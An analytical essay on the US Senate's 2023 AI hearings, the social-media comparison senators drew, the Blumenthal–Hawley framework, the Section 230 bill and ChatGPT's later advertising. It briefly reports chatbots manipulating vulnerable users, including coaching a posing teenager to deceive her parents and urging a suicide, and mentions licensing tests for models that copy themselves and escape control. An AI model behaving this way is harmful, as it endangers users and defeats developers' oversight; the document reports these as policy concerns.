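# The comparison with social media in the US Senate's 2023 AI hearings

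## What the senators said in 2023 and the failure they had in mind

In 2023 several US senators argued that Congress should regulate artificial intelligence early, because it had regulated social media too late or not at all. They made this argument at hearings of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

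The hearings took place on 16 May, 25 July and 12 September 2023. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcripts are all titled *Oversight of A.I.* The May transcript is subtitled *Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the July transcript *Principles for Regulation* (2024), and the September transcript *Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The witnesses in May were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of current AI methods. In July the subcommittee heard Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The September witnesses were William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; Brad Smith, Microsoft's president; and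 Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Nobody from Meta, TikTok or Twitter testified, and no witness defended the social media industry's record.

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, shields online services from most liability for content their users post, so someone defamed in a post can usually sue its author but usually not the platform. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to users. Montgomery said in May that IBM had long wanted liability to depend on a standard of reasonable care.

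At the May hearing, Hawley proposed a private right of action for AI, a statutory right for harmed individuals to sue without waiting for a government agency. Altman asked whether people could not already sue OpenAI, and Hawley answered that he did not think any federal right of action guaranteed that a person harmed by generative AI could get into court. Blumenthal said a duty of care fits well with a private right of action. The duty sets the standard a company must meet, and the right of action lets the injured person enforce it.

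### Delay, breathing space and the right to sue

Blumenthal opened the first hearing with a recording that sounded like him deploring what happens when technology outpaces regulation. Software had cloned his voice from his Senate speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then said, speaking for himself, that Congress had faced the same choice with social media and had failed to act when it had the chance. He listed the results as online predators, toxic content and the exploitation of children. He mentioned the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which he was working on with the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, as a late attempt to fix these problems.

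Blumenthal was most explicit in July when, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he defined the mistake on social media as "to delay and disregard the dangers". In September he warned that if Congress waited too long, AI would be even harder to contain than social media. Marcus had already suggested in May why delay might be so harmful, saying that with social media, many unfortunate decisions got locked in. On this account, the dangers were visible, and Congress let them grow until they were difficult to reverse. Blumenthal recalled calling for the abolition of Section 230 some 15 years earlier, when people thought the idea completely unrealistic.

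Dick Durbin of Illinois, the Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, described something closer to a deliberate decision. He said in May that the government had been inclined to get out of the way of online platforms as a new industry, give them "breathing space" and see what happened, and he cited Section 230 as an example. He named child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales among the consequences. Durbin said he was not sure he was happy with the outcome, and Altman replied that he was not happy with it either.

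Durbin also doubted that Congress could do much better this time. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he called Congress's record on rapid technological change humbling and said the Senate's founders had meant it to slow things down. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who had served in both chambers, thought Congress could not keep up. If they were right, part of the delay that Blumenthal regretted comes from how Congress works, and resolving to be quicker will not remove it.

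Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the senior Republican on the full committee, had a narrower complaint, about the legal shield. To explain its original reasoning, he compared internet companies to the owner of a billboard. A person slandered on the billboard can sue the slanderer, but Congress chose not to let the victim sue the owner because it wanted the internet to flourish. Graham then described a child being bullied through an app whose terms of use promise to prevent bullying. Her mother calls the company three times and gets no response, the child kills herself, and the family cannot sue. He asked the witnesses whether they agreed that "we don't want to do that again", and Altman said yes.

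Graham's example has little to do with lateness, because Congress could have acted promptly and still left this mother in the same position by passing a law with the same immunity.

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, gave probably the most accurate short history at any of the hearings. She said in July that Congress had not got ahead of the problem with Section 230 and similar measures, which it had adopted for perhaps good reasons at the time, and that it then did nothing. Her version separates the original decision from the inaction that followed, and the two errors suggest somewhat different lessons. Congress wrote Section 230 early, while the commercial internet was young, and by 2023 senators of both parties counted it among their mistakes. Blumenthal did so in the same May speech in which he complained of delay. Anyone who accepts Durbin's or Graham's diagnosis has reason to examine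 whom an early AI law would excuse from liability, and passing it quickly would not settle that question.

### What Congress could not see and what the companies built

Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said in May that Congress must not be as late with generative AI as it had been with social media, because the consequences, good and bad, would be larger "by orders of magnitude". One reason he gave for the lateness was that Congress had never got a proper view of how the platforms' algorithms worked, which he thought it needed before it could regulate them. He pointed to a bipartisan bill that would open the algorithms to scrutiny, and said that Congress had struggled to do even that much.

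Russell's testimony in July supports Coons's complaint. Russell had spent three years negotiating a research agreement with one of the large platforms, but the company decided at the end not to go ahead. When he told this to the director of the digital division at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, the director said Russell was about the tenth person to report the same experience. This is one researcher's account and a second-hand count, and Russell did not name the platform. Still, it suggests that the companies caused some of the ignorance in Washington.

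Blackburn and Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, implicitly disagreed about how social media came to harm children. Blackburn said in July that nobody had intended the harm. She said people had used the technology in ways that nobody foresaw, and she and her colleagues were now cleaning up because the right guardrails had been missing. Ossoff had told Altman in May that companies whose revenue depends on screen time design their systems to maximise the engagement of all users, including children, "with perverse results". By Blackburn's account, better foresight might have prevented the damage, but Ossoff attributed it to how the companies earn their money, so by his reasoning an AI company with the same source of income would probably repeat it.

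Altman told Ossoff that OpenAI did not depend on advertising and was so short of chips that it would prefer people to use its products less. Later in the hearing, Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked him whether OpenAI would ever carry advertisements. Altman said that he liked the subscription model but "wouldn't say never". He therefore did not fully answer Ossoff's warning, which applies more strongly to a company that sells attention than to one that sells subscriptions.

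Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, wanted to avoid repeating a different failure. He said that social media companies had not invested enough in moderating content in languages other than English, and that most research on fairness in language models had likewise concentrated on English. He described neglect by companies and did not say what Congress should have done about it. One merit of his version is that anyone can check it by testing models in different languages. Altman replied that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, was good at a large number of languages, while its predecessors had been good mainly at English. He added that the company had worked with the government of Iceland to include Icelandic.

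Booker called it terrifying that so few companies controlled so much of people's lives. He said he had repeatedly heard promises that a new technology would spread opportunity widely, only to see them fail. Marcus shared his worry about the concentration of power in a few companies. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Altman conceded that only a few companies would be able to build the most advanced models, but he saw some advantage in that because the public would have fewer companies to watch.

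### Hawley's version

Hawley also focused on concentrated corporate power, but he came to the social media comparison more slowly than Blumenthal did. He did not mention social media in his opening statement in May. He asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power to ordinary people, or like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day", and said that nobody in the room knew.

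Hawley brought up social media when he questioned Altman. He said that the major platforms already collected huge amounts of personal data, and that an AI system trained on it might learn exactly what holds each person's attention. He imagined AI "supercharging that war for attention", the competition for clicks from which the platforms make their money. Altman agreed that this was a concern and said that other companies were already using AI to predict which advertisements a user would like. Hawley was worried about what AI would do in the hands of the platforms, a concern that doesn't depend on AI resembling social media.

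By July he was making the comparison explicitly, arguing that the same companies were involved. "It's all the same people," he said, naming Google, Microsoft and Meta. He also blamed the Senate leadership of both parties, saying he had heard a lot of talk about Big Tech but had seen no meaningful bill reach the floor.

The evidence on Hawley's claim about the companies is mixed, and is stronger on who stood to profit than on who was in charge. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had released an AI model called LLaMA, and Hawley and Blumenthal had written to the company about it. Questioning Amodei, Hawley cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 percent, and that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI approached 49 percent. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Amodei called the report about Google broadly correct but added that Google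 controlled no seats on Anthropic's board and that the relationship was mainly about hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic were new companies, and neither ran a social network in 2023, but both had older technology companies as investors and suppliers.

His best-known statement came in September, when he said that thirty years earlier Congress had "outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world", with results that he called nearly an unmitigated disaster. This history is imprecise. Thirty years earlier was 1993, three years before Section 230 and about a decade before Facebook. Section 230 also predates social media, so the Congress that passed it could not have handed social media to anyone. It wrote a general rule for online services, and social media companies later emerged and grew very large under that rule. Durbin's dating fits better. In May he had said that the abuse of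 children on social media had been waiting for attention for almost two decades.

The loose chronology matters less to Hawley's argument than it would to Graham's, because Hawley was mainly objecting to companies' freedom to experiment on the public. This was clear in a long exchange with Smith about Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, which was open to children from the age of 13. Hawley wanted Microsoft to commit to a minimum age of 18, and he cited a *New York Times* journalist whom the chatbot had urged to leave his wife. Smith replied that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break a system then available to only 20,000 people, and that Microsoft had fixed the fault the next day. He also said he did not want to deny an eighth grader help with algebra.

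The offer of quick repairs made Hawley more worried. He said that learning from failures meant somebody's children would have to experience them. In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he says that social media companies made billions while giving the country a mental health crisis, and asks, "Why would we want to run that experiment again with AI?" He cited no research for his mental health claim, and Smith did not dispute it.

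### How early the senators meant

Blumenthal said in May that Congress had an obligation to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". Earlier in the same speech he had listed harms that "we've seen" already, among them disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, impersonation fraud and deepfakes. Taken literally, his deadline had passed before the first hearing began. He may have meant larger dangers, such as the loss of millions of jobs, which he called perhaps his biggest nightmare. When Booker said that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, Marcus replied that some genies were already out and more were to come from more bottles, which allowed for both present and future harms.

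Blumenthal made the argument better in July, when he said that the problems were becoming more common, more serious and more difficult to solve each day. If waiting makes the problems harder to solve, there is reason to act even after the first harm, so this argument could apply to a technology already in wide use. His barn door metaphor in September again implied a deadline for acting, but Dally testified at the same hearing that AI algorithms were already widely published and available to all.

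An open letter that spring, which Marcus signed, had called for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hawley asked all three May witnesses about a pause, and none of them argued for halting all development. Marcus wanted outsiders to review a system's safety before it was deployed to something like 100 million people. Altman preferred audits and safety standards to a pause of fixed length, and Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Hawley did not endorse a pause himself, but he pressed her on whether one might give people time to develop safety standards.

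Blumenthal and Booker both rejected a halt, for different reasons. Blumenthal thought it unwise because the rest of the world would not wait, and stopping would amount to "sticking our head in the sand". Booker thought it impossible because there was no body that could force companies to comply. By July Blumenthal was making much the same point as Booker, comparing the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Both wanted rules for companies that would keep building AI, and the hearings produced many proposals, from government licences to lawsuits.

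John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was less sure that Congress was fit to write such rules. In May he asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, and that they might still end up "plunging in with enthusiasm" and damaging it. Blumenthal opened the September hearing by saying that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Kennedy said at that hearing that senators were not nearly ready to write a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose", and that he expected small steps. His own bill with Senator Brian Schatz would give consumers the right to know when AI had generated content and who owned the system.

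## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the choice between an agency and lawsuits

Blumenthal and Hawley announced the Bipartisan Framework for a U.S. AI Act in September 2023, days before the subcommittee's third hearing. It is a short, five-part outline for a law, not a bill. Its first two parts combine a licensing agency with private lawsuits, which Hawley had presented as alternatives in May.

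### The dispute over remedies in May

Graham told the May witnesses that there were three time-tested ways to protect consumers from a product: statutes, lawsuits and agencies. He said that no statute covered AI and that he wanted an agency. His model was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants. He argued that an agency that could grant and revoke licences would give AI companies a strong incentive to behave, because they could lose their business. Altman agreed with him throughout.

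Altman had suggested licensing in his opening statement, and he gave Kennedy more detail. He proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. The agency would set safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results. When Ossoff asked where the threshold for licensing should be, Altman said the easiest measure was how much computing power goes into a model. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as change people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the licences were meant for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do in 2023.

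Marcus wanted a Cabinet-level organisation because there were many risks and keeping up with them would take a lot of technical expertise. His partial model was the Food and Drug Administration. A company would have to show that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it widely, and the agency could recall the product afterwards. Welch favoured an agency because he thought Congress was too slow. He pointed out that Congress had created a commission when the railroads were overriding farmers' interests, and another when Wall Street had no rules. His proposal would have covered social media as well as AI.

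Montgomery disagreed, at least at first. IBM wanted what she called precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency, she said "I don't think so", though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. She told Coons that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that nobody should slow them down while real harms were occurring. That is a good argument for anyone who mainly regrets the delay in regulating social media, because a new agency takes time to build. Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono doubted that rules for particular uses could work when the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. When Booker later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialised agency as well,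 Montgomery said "absolutely", so she and Graham disagreed less than their exchange suggested.

Hawley objected to agencies on principle. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he said that they usually get captured by the interests they are supposed to regulate, and that this had been the country's history for 100 years. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He proposed a broad private right of action that would allow class actions, in which many injured people sue together. His examples of harm were medical and election misinformation.

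Marcus answered that this would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and would be too slow, since litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether it would really be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it would. Hawley said that the threat of a lawsuit was powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

Marcus and Hawley were partly addressing different questions. Marcus was thinking of how long an injured person waits for a judgment, while Hawley was thinking of how a company behaves when it expects to be sued. A company may change its product years before any verdict, so lawsuits can deter even when courts are slow. But this works only if the company believes a plaintiff could win, and Marcus also said that the law had gaps and no way of dealing with misinformation produced wholesale, such as billions of false items from a foreign actor.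 It is hard to see who would sue over that, or whom. Klobuchar had raised a more practical difficulty earlier in the hearing, while discussing AI companies' use of news articles. She said small newspapers could not be expected to sue all the time because they would never keep up.

Supporters of an agency acknowledged its risks when Welch asked the witnesses about them. Altman said it could slow American companies while China advanced, and could impose burdens that OpenAI could carry but a smaller firm could not. Marcus named regulatory capture, meaning rules that only appear to do something while keeping small competitors out. He shared this worry with Hawley but still wanted an agency.

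Blumenthal had been a federal prosecutor and Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, and he warned from that experience that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. He added that for every success in government regulation, one could think of five failures. He concluded that the details of enforcement mattered more than the words "licensing" and "new agency", not that Congress should give up on an agency.

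### The framework's five parts

The first part would set up a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. The text published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office applies it to companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and to companies that develop models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Licensing the first group follows Altman's idea of regulating powerful systems whatever their purpose. Licensing the second is closer to Montgomery's idea of regulating risky uses, although it places the duty on the developer.

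These companies would have to register with the oversight body and give it information about their models. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and it would monitor technical developments and the economic effects of AI, including on employment.

The framework sets no threshold for "sophisticated" and does not specify whether a company would need a licence to train a model, to release it, or both. It also does not mention refusing or revoking a licence, the power Graham thought would make companies behave. Without that power, the scheme would be closer to compulsory registration with inspections. The framework also went further than Altman had in May by using GPT-4 as its example, since GPT-4 was already on the market and he had wanted licences for later,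 stronger systems. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted news reports that the framework would become the basis of a bill, which would have had to settle these points.

The second part, on legal accountability, would let the oversight body and private individuals sue AI companies. Individuals could sue when a model breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused other harm that a court can recognise. Congress would extend the law to new kinds of harm that existing law did not cover, and would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Under the framework, Congress would also directly prohibit sexually explicit deepfakes of real people made without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

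Blumenthal and Hawley therefore included both remedies, and tried to fix some of the weaknesses each had seen in an agency. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff were meant to reduce capture and the movement of staff between regulator and industry. These rules address Hawley's complaint about who controls the regulator, but not the danger Altman and Marcus described, that honest officials might write rules only large companies can afford to follow. The framework also suggests letting state attorneys general enforce the law, which would have added experienced lawyers to a new and possibly weak agency. It does not cover the agency's budget or how it would recruit scientists, although Blumenthal had said in May that everything depended on these.

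Under the third part, on national security, Congress would use export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that commit gross human rights violations.

The fourth part, on transparency, would require developers to give users and companies building on their models the essential facts about training data, accuracy, safety and limitations, in simple language. Developers would also have to give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate a model. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database of models and the harm they had caused.

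The last part would protect consumers and children. Companies using AI in high-risk or consequential situations would have to install "safety brakes", including telling people when AI is making a decision and giving them the right to have a human review it. Consumers would control how AI systems use their personal data. For children, the framework proposes only "strict limits" on generative AI and doesn't specify an age or a banned product.

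### Which parts came from social media

The part of the framework on legal accountability has the clearest origin, because the bereaved mother Graham described could not sue under Section 230, and this part would have denied AI companies the same defence from the start. The research access in the transparency part addresses Coons's complaint about the platforms' algorithms. It is much like the bill that he, Klobuchar and the Louisiana Republican Bill Cassidy had written to give researchers access to social media data. The limits for children address the harms that Blumenthal and Durbin had listed. Control over personal data addresses a failure that Coons admitted in May, when he said that Congress had not delivered on data privacy even though industry was asking for it.

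Licensing fits the history of social media less well. Testing before release would meet Hawley's objection to experiments on the public and involve the government before a product had hundreds of millions of users. But the senators' main complaints about social media were about immunity, secrecy and delay, all of which Congress could have addressed without requiring licences. Graham based his argument for licensing on nuclear power, and Marcus based his on medicines. Someone can accept the social media comparison in full and still think licensing is the wrong remedy.

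The export controls have no counterpart in the senators' account of social media. The closest was Russian interference in elections, which Klobuchar mentioned in May, but that concerned what foreigners posted on American platforms rather than the export of the platforms themselves. The right to human review of an automated decision also has a different background. Montgomery's examples were companies that discriminate in lending or hiring because they rely too heavily on an AI tool, and she said that the law already held them responsible. Monitoring the effect of AI on jobs is also new. Perhaps half of the framework, then, is meant to correct the mistake on social media, and the rest addresses other concerns about AI.

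### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Blumenthal and Hawley had already turned one piece of the second part into a bill. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley announced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 14 June 2023 in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023). According to Tech Policy Press, which tracks technology bills, the bill would remove Section 230 protection whenever the conduct behind a claim involves the use or provision of generative AI. It defines generative AI as a system that can produce new text, images, audio or other media from prompts or other data that a person supplies.

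It was uncertain whether such systems had this protection at all. Section 230 covers only content that a third party provides, and in May Marcus distinguished between reproducing content and generating it. A forum that displays a user's lie only reproduces it, but a chatbot that invents a sexual harassment allegation against a law professor, one of Marcus's examples, generates the lie itself, and there is no obvious third party to sue instead. The distinction is less clear when a chatbot repeats a false statement from a website almost word for word, or when a user writes most of a defamatory text and asks the system to polish it. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the protection and that Section 230 was not even the right framework. Marcus correctly pointed out that the question was still unsettled, since a company's statement at a hearing does not decide how a court will rule.

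The bill would have settled the question for chatbots, but its wording also covered other services. Section 230 ordinarily protects a social network from liability for the posts it hosts. If a user wrote a post with a chatbot's help, a plaintiff could argue that the claim "involves" generative AI and that the network has therefore lost this protection. *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, published by Techdirt, a technology blog strongly opposed to the bill, makes this objection and says that anyone who used AI would get less protection than everyone else.

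Groups that rarely agree with one another also opposed the bill. On 11 December 2023, they sent a joint letter to the Senate's leaders, calling the bill sweeping and warning of damage to free expression, content moderation and innovation. The signatories included the industry group Chamber of Progress, the conservative Americans for Prosperity, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). The R Street Institute (2023) also signed.

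### Hawley's request and Cruz's objection

Two days later Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. The exchange is in the Congressional Record, under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), because the Senate was considering the annual defence bill that day.

Hawley said that the bill contained no regulation and no new standards, and would only make technology companies liable like any other company. He mentioned a man who had killed himself after a chatbot asked why he had not done it sooner. Without naming a source, he also said that 58 percent of young people had used generative AI in the past year, and almost 30 percent had used it to deal with anxiety or mental health problems. He said that companies always promised they had fixed the latest fault, and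 that it was time to let parents "trust but verify" by going to court.

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected that the committee, which had jurisdiction over the bill, had not held a hearing on it or considered or amended the text. He also wanted to keep the American lead in AI investment. Investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI start-ups that year, by his figures more than twice as much as in the rest of the world combined and more than 14 times as much as in Chinese AI companies. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad, but he wanted to narrow it for particular purposes, as Congress had done for websites that profited from sex trafficking. He suggested withdrawing the immunity from companies that censor speech, but feared that repealing large parts of Section 230 would lead to more censorship.

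Hawley reminded Cruz that he had once favoured simply letting people sue technology companies, and asked why AI should be different. Cruz answered that he was still open to using liability, but in a "focused, targeted way". He did not think it prudent to unleash trial lawyers on every technology company over AI.

This was close to the "breathing space" that Durbin regretted giving online platforms, but Cruz had a better case than that parallel suggests. He was objecting to an untested, broadly worded bill, and he offered to work with Hawley on a narrower one.

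Hawley replied that he wanted AI companies to be as liable as other firms, not more so. His example was Johnson & Johnson, which he said stopped putting asbestos in baby powder because people sued it. He argued that only in court was a working person equal to a giant corporation, while lobbying drowned out ordinary voices in the Senate. "They may win; they may not," he said of the parents, but at least they could go to court. The bill went no further that day, and LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* page lists no step after its referral to the Commerce Committee in June.

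### What removing the immunity would have achieved

Hawley's December speech is hard to reconcile with what he had said in May. In December he told the Senate that a parent whose child had received suicidal advice from a chatbot could do nothing in court, because the government had given the companies immunity. In May he had told Altman, "you're not protected by Section 230", and had said that what was missing was a federal right of action. He also reported in December that every company he had asked denied being covered by Section 230. If the companies were right, his bill would have changed little for the chatbot makers themselves, except that plaintiffs would not have had to argue about immunity at the start of a case.

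That could still help a family with limited money a good deal. But the bill would have removed a defence without creating a claim, so a parent would still have needed to show that the company had broken some existing law. Techdirt made this point about the journalist in the Bing Chat episode, asking what legal claim he could bring against Microsoft. The framework addressed this problem by pairing the change to Section 230 with private rights of action and new law for new harms. The bill that Hawley took to the floor contained only the change to Section 230, so it was a weaker test of "let people sue you" than the plan he had described to the witnesses in May.

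Another concern was whether people could afford to sue. Marcus had worried about time, and Klobuchar about plaintiffs who could not keep up. Hawley came close to conceding the same weakness at a later hearing, after Cruz had blocked his bill. According to his office's report, *Hawley Calls on Congress to Protect Americans' Work Products & Images*, he described the fear of having one's image manipulated and one's reputation ruined, and asked what a person could do about it. "Go file a legal suit?" he said. "Most people don't have money for that."

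Class actions would help where a product injures many people in a similar way, as contaminated baby powder might. They would help less with a single faked image or a single conversation between a chatbot and a teenager, because each case depends on its own facts. People with that kind of injury may benefit more from the framework's provision that lets the oversight body, and possibly state attorneys general, sue on their behalf.

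## The case against the comparison with social media

The senators' case for acting early assumes that AI resembles social media, that Congress was wrong to leave social media alone, and that early rules would do more good than harm. Critics have disputed all three assumptions.

### A tool that people use alone

Altman rejected the comparison in May 2023, when Klobuchar asked him about elections. She and her staff had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long lines at a church polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and to say where voters should go instead. ChatGPT gave the address 1234 Elm Street, which Klobuchar called completely fake. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Altman said that thinking about AI in the same way as social media was tempting, "but this is not social media", and that AI therefore needed a different response.

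Altman called ChatGPT a "single-player experience". One person asks for a text and checks or revises it, and nobody else sees the result unless that person shares it. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he made a similar point about disinformation, which has to be distributed as well as produced before it does significant harm. Social networks distribute it. A law about how a platform ranks posts, or how fast it removes them, would have little to regulate in a private conversation with a chatbot.

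Klobuchar replied that other companies would offer such tools too, and that if all of them produced false election information, earlier Russian interference would turn out to be only a small part of the problem. Altman's distinction doesn't really answer this, because if chatbots make falsehoods easy to produce and social networks spread them, each technology makes the other's problems worse, however different the two are.

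Marcus's distinction between reproducing content and generating it suggests that AI companies should bear more responsibility than social media companies, since a company whose product writes a false accusation is closer to an author than to the owner of a billboard. Marcus also doubted that having no audience made chatbots safer. He told the subcommittee that chatbots would shape people's opinions without people noticing, perhaps more than social media could. He cited an early study, not yet peer reviewed, which found that talking to an opinionated language model changed users' views.

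In one of Marcus's examples, a chatbot available to millions of children told someone posing as a 13-year-old girl how to deceive her parents about travelling with a 31-year-old man. The exchange did not depend on likes, followers or a feed. It was also private, so a parent or researcher was less likely to notice it than a public post. But it was a single test. Like the suicide that Marcus described and Hawley later raised in the Senate, it shows that a chatbot can behave dangerously with a vulnerable person, not how often that happens.

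Altman accepted some of this. He told Ossoff that AI systems could influence people in obvious and subtle ways, and that this mattered particularly for children. ChatGPT's rules required users to be at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's permission. He said people got around such limits all the time, so OpenAI blocked some things it would have allowed if it had known all its users were adults.

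He repeated the distinction at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025. He told Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, that AI was "quite different than social media", at least in its current form, because people used it one-on-one (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). He thought it was a little dangerous to discuss the two in the same way.

At the same hearing, Altman told Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, that people were relying on AI more and more for life advice and emotional support. He did not think this was all bad, but said it was new and needed careful watching. He also told Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, that people shared more information with AI systems than with earlier technology, and that the systems were most useful when they knew the user well. Altman is probably right that a senator who thinks only about feeds and viral posts will miss these risks. But the risks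 are reasons to write different rules for AI, and they do not make rules any less urgent.

### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

In 2023, Altman also distinguished OpenAI from social media by its business model, saying it did not depend on advertising or try to get people to use its products more. His written testimony added that the company did not use user data to build advertising profiles of people. But Marcus told Hawley that very finely targeted advertising was definitely coming to the industry, though he did not know which company would introduce it. He had also warned in his opening statement that "missions drift".

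In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test advertisements in the United States for adults using the free version of ChatGPT or Go, a subscription costing $8 a month. Labeled advertisements related to the current conversation would appear below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI promised that the advertisements would not influence the answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that it would always offer a paid version without advertisements. During the test, it would show no advertisements to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be minors, and none near topics such as mental health or politics.

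OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly after its launch in February. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

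The latest figure comes from EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in early December that the annualized rate had risen from $2 billion before the holiday period to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a busy day for online shopping. The rate may well fall again. Even on generous assumptions, these rates imply total advertising revenue of less than $1.5 billion for 2026. OpenAI had said in April that it expected $2.5 billion, according to The Daily Upside.

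Ossoff's warning about companies that depend on screen time now applies to part of OpenAI's income, because more conversations give the company more places to put advertisements. OpenAI states in its published principles, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This addresses Ossoff's concern directly, but it is a promise about the company's own conduct, and OpenAI named no outside body to check it.

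The change since 2023 is clearest in the use of personal data. By August 2026, depending on the country and the user's settings, ChatGPT could choose advertisements based on the current conversation and on interests shown in the person's wider ChatGPT activity. Advertisers could also target "custom audiences". OpenAI said that users could control personalisation and that advertisers did not see private conversations. Even so, this is much closer to the profiling that Altman denied in 2023, and to what Hawley feared when he asked about AI systems that can identify what holds each person's attention.

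ChatGPT's advertising is still more like a search engine's than a social feed's. OpenAI reported that most campaigns either paid by the click or used bidding aimed at a particular outcome, and that many users came to ChatGPT with a decision to make, such as which software to buy. A company paid in this way has a strong reason to influence users as they decide, and perhaps less reason to keep them scrolling for hours. OpenAI also still earns money from subscriptions and business customers. Its advertising does not show that ChatGPT harms anyone, but the company can no longer claim, as Altman did in 2023, that its business model clearly sets it apart from social media.

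### Whether the light touch was a mistake

Cruz disputed the senators' account of history. Opening a May 2025 hearing as chair of the Commerce Committee, he urged Congress to treat AI as it had treated the early internet. He said Washington had deliberately chosen light regulation in the 1990s. Congress deregulated under the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and put a moratorium on internet taxes in 1998, while President Clinton negotiated agreements that protected American intellectual property abroad.

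Cruz called the results extraordinary. According to Lima-Strong, he said that by 2000 the country had seen five straight years of record gains in productivity and investment growth, along with hundreds of thousands of new jobs. European countries had meanwhile adopted heavy regulation. He said the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 but the American one was now more than 50 percent larger, and he attributed the gap almost entirely to technology and shale energy. Only 6 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups went to firms in the European Union, a tenth of the American share.

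Altman supported this account with his own story. He grew up in St Louis during the internet boom and taught himself to program at night in the attic, which he said led directly to his founding OpenAI. He did not think the internet could have happened anywhere but the United States, and he wanted a similar approach to AI.

Cruz and Durbin were describing much the same policy. The Telecommunications Act contained Section 230, so the "breathing space" that Durbin regretted was part of what Cruz wanted to repeat.

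Cruz's evidence is good on the 1990s but much weaker on social media, because the growth he described up to 2000 came before Facebook existed. That growth suggests that light rules suited young internet companies, but it cannot show that Congress was right to keep the same rules once a few platforms had hundreds of millions of users. Everything Cruz said about the 1990s is compatible with Klobuchar's account, in which Congress had decent reasons for its first decision and then did nothing.

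The comparison with Europe is also hard to interpret because regulation was only one of many differences. Cruz himself partly credited shale energy. Smith, testifying again for Microsoft, said America's greatest advantage in 50 years of digital technology had been bringing the world's best people to the country and giving them access to venture capital. If Smith is right, Europe might have lagged even with American rules.

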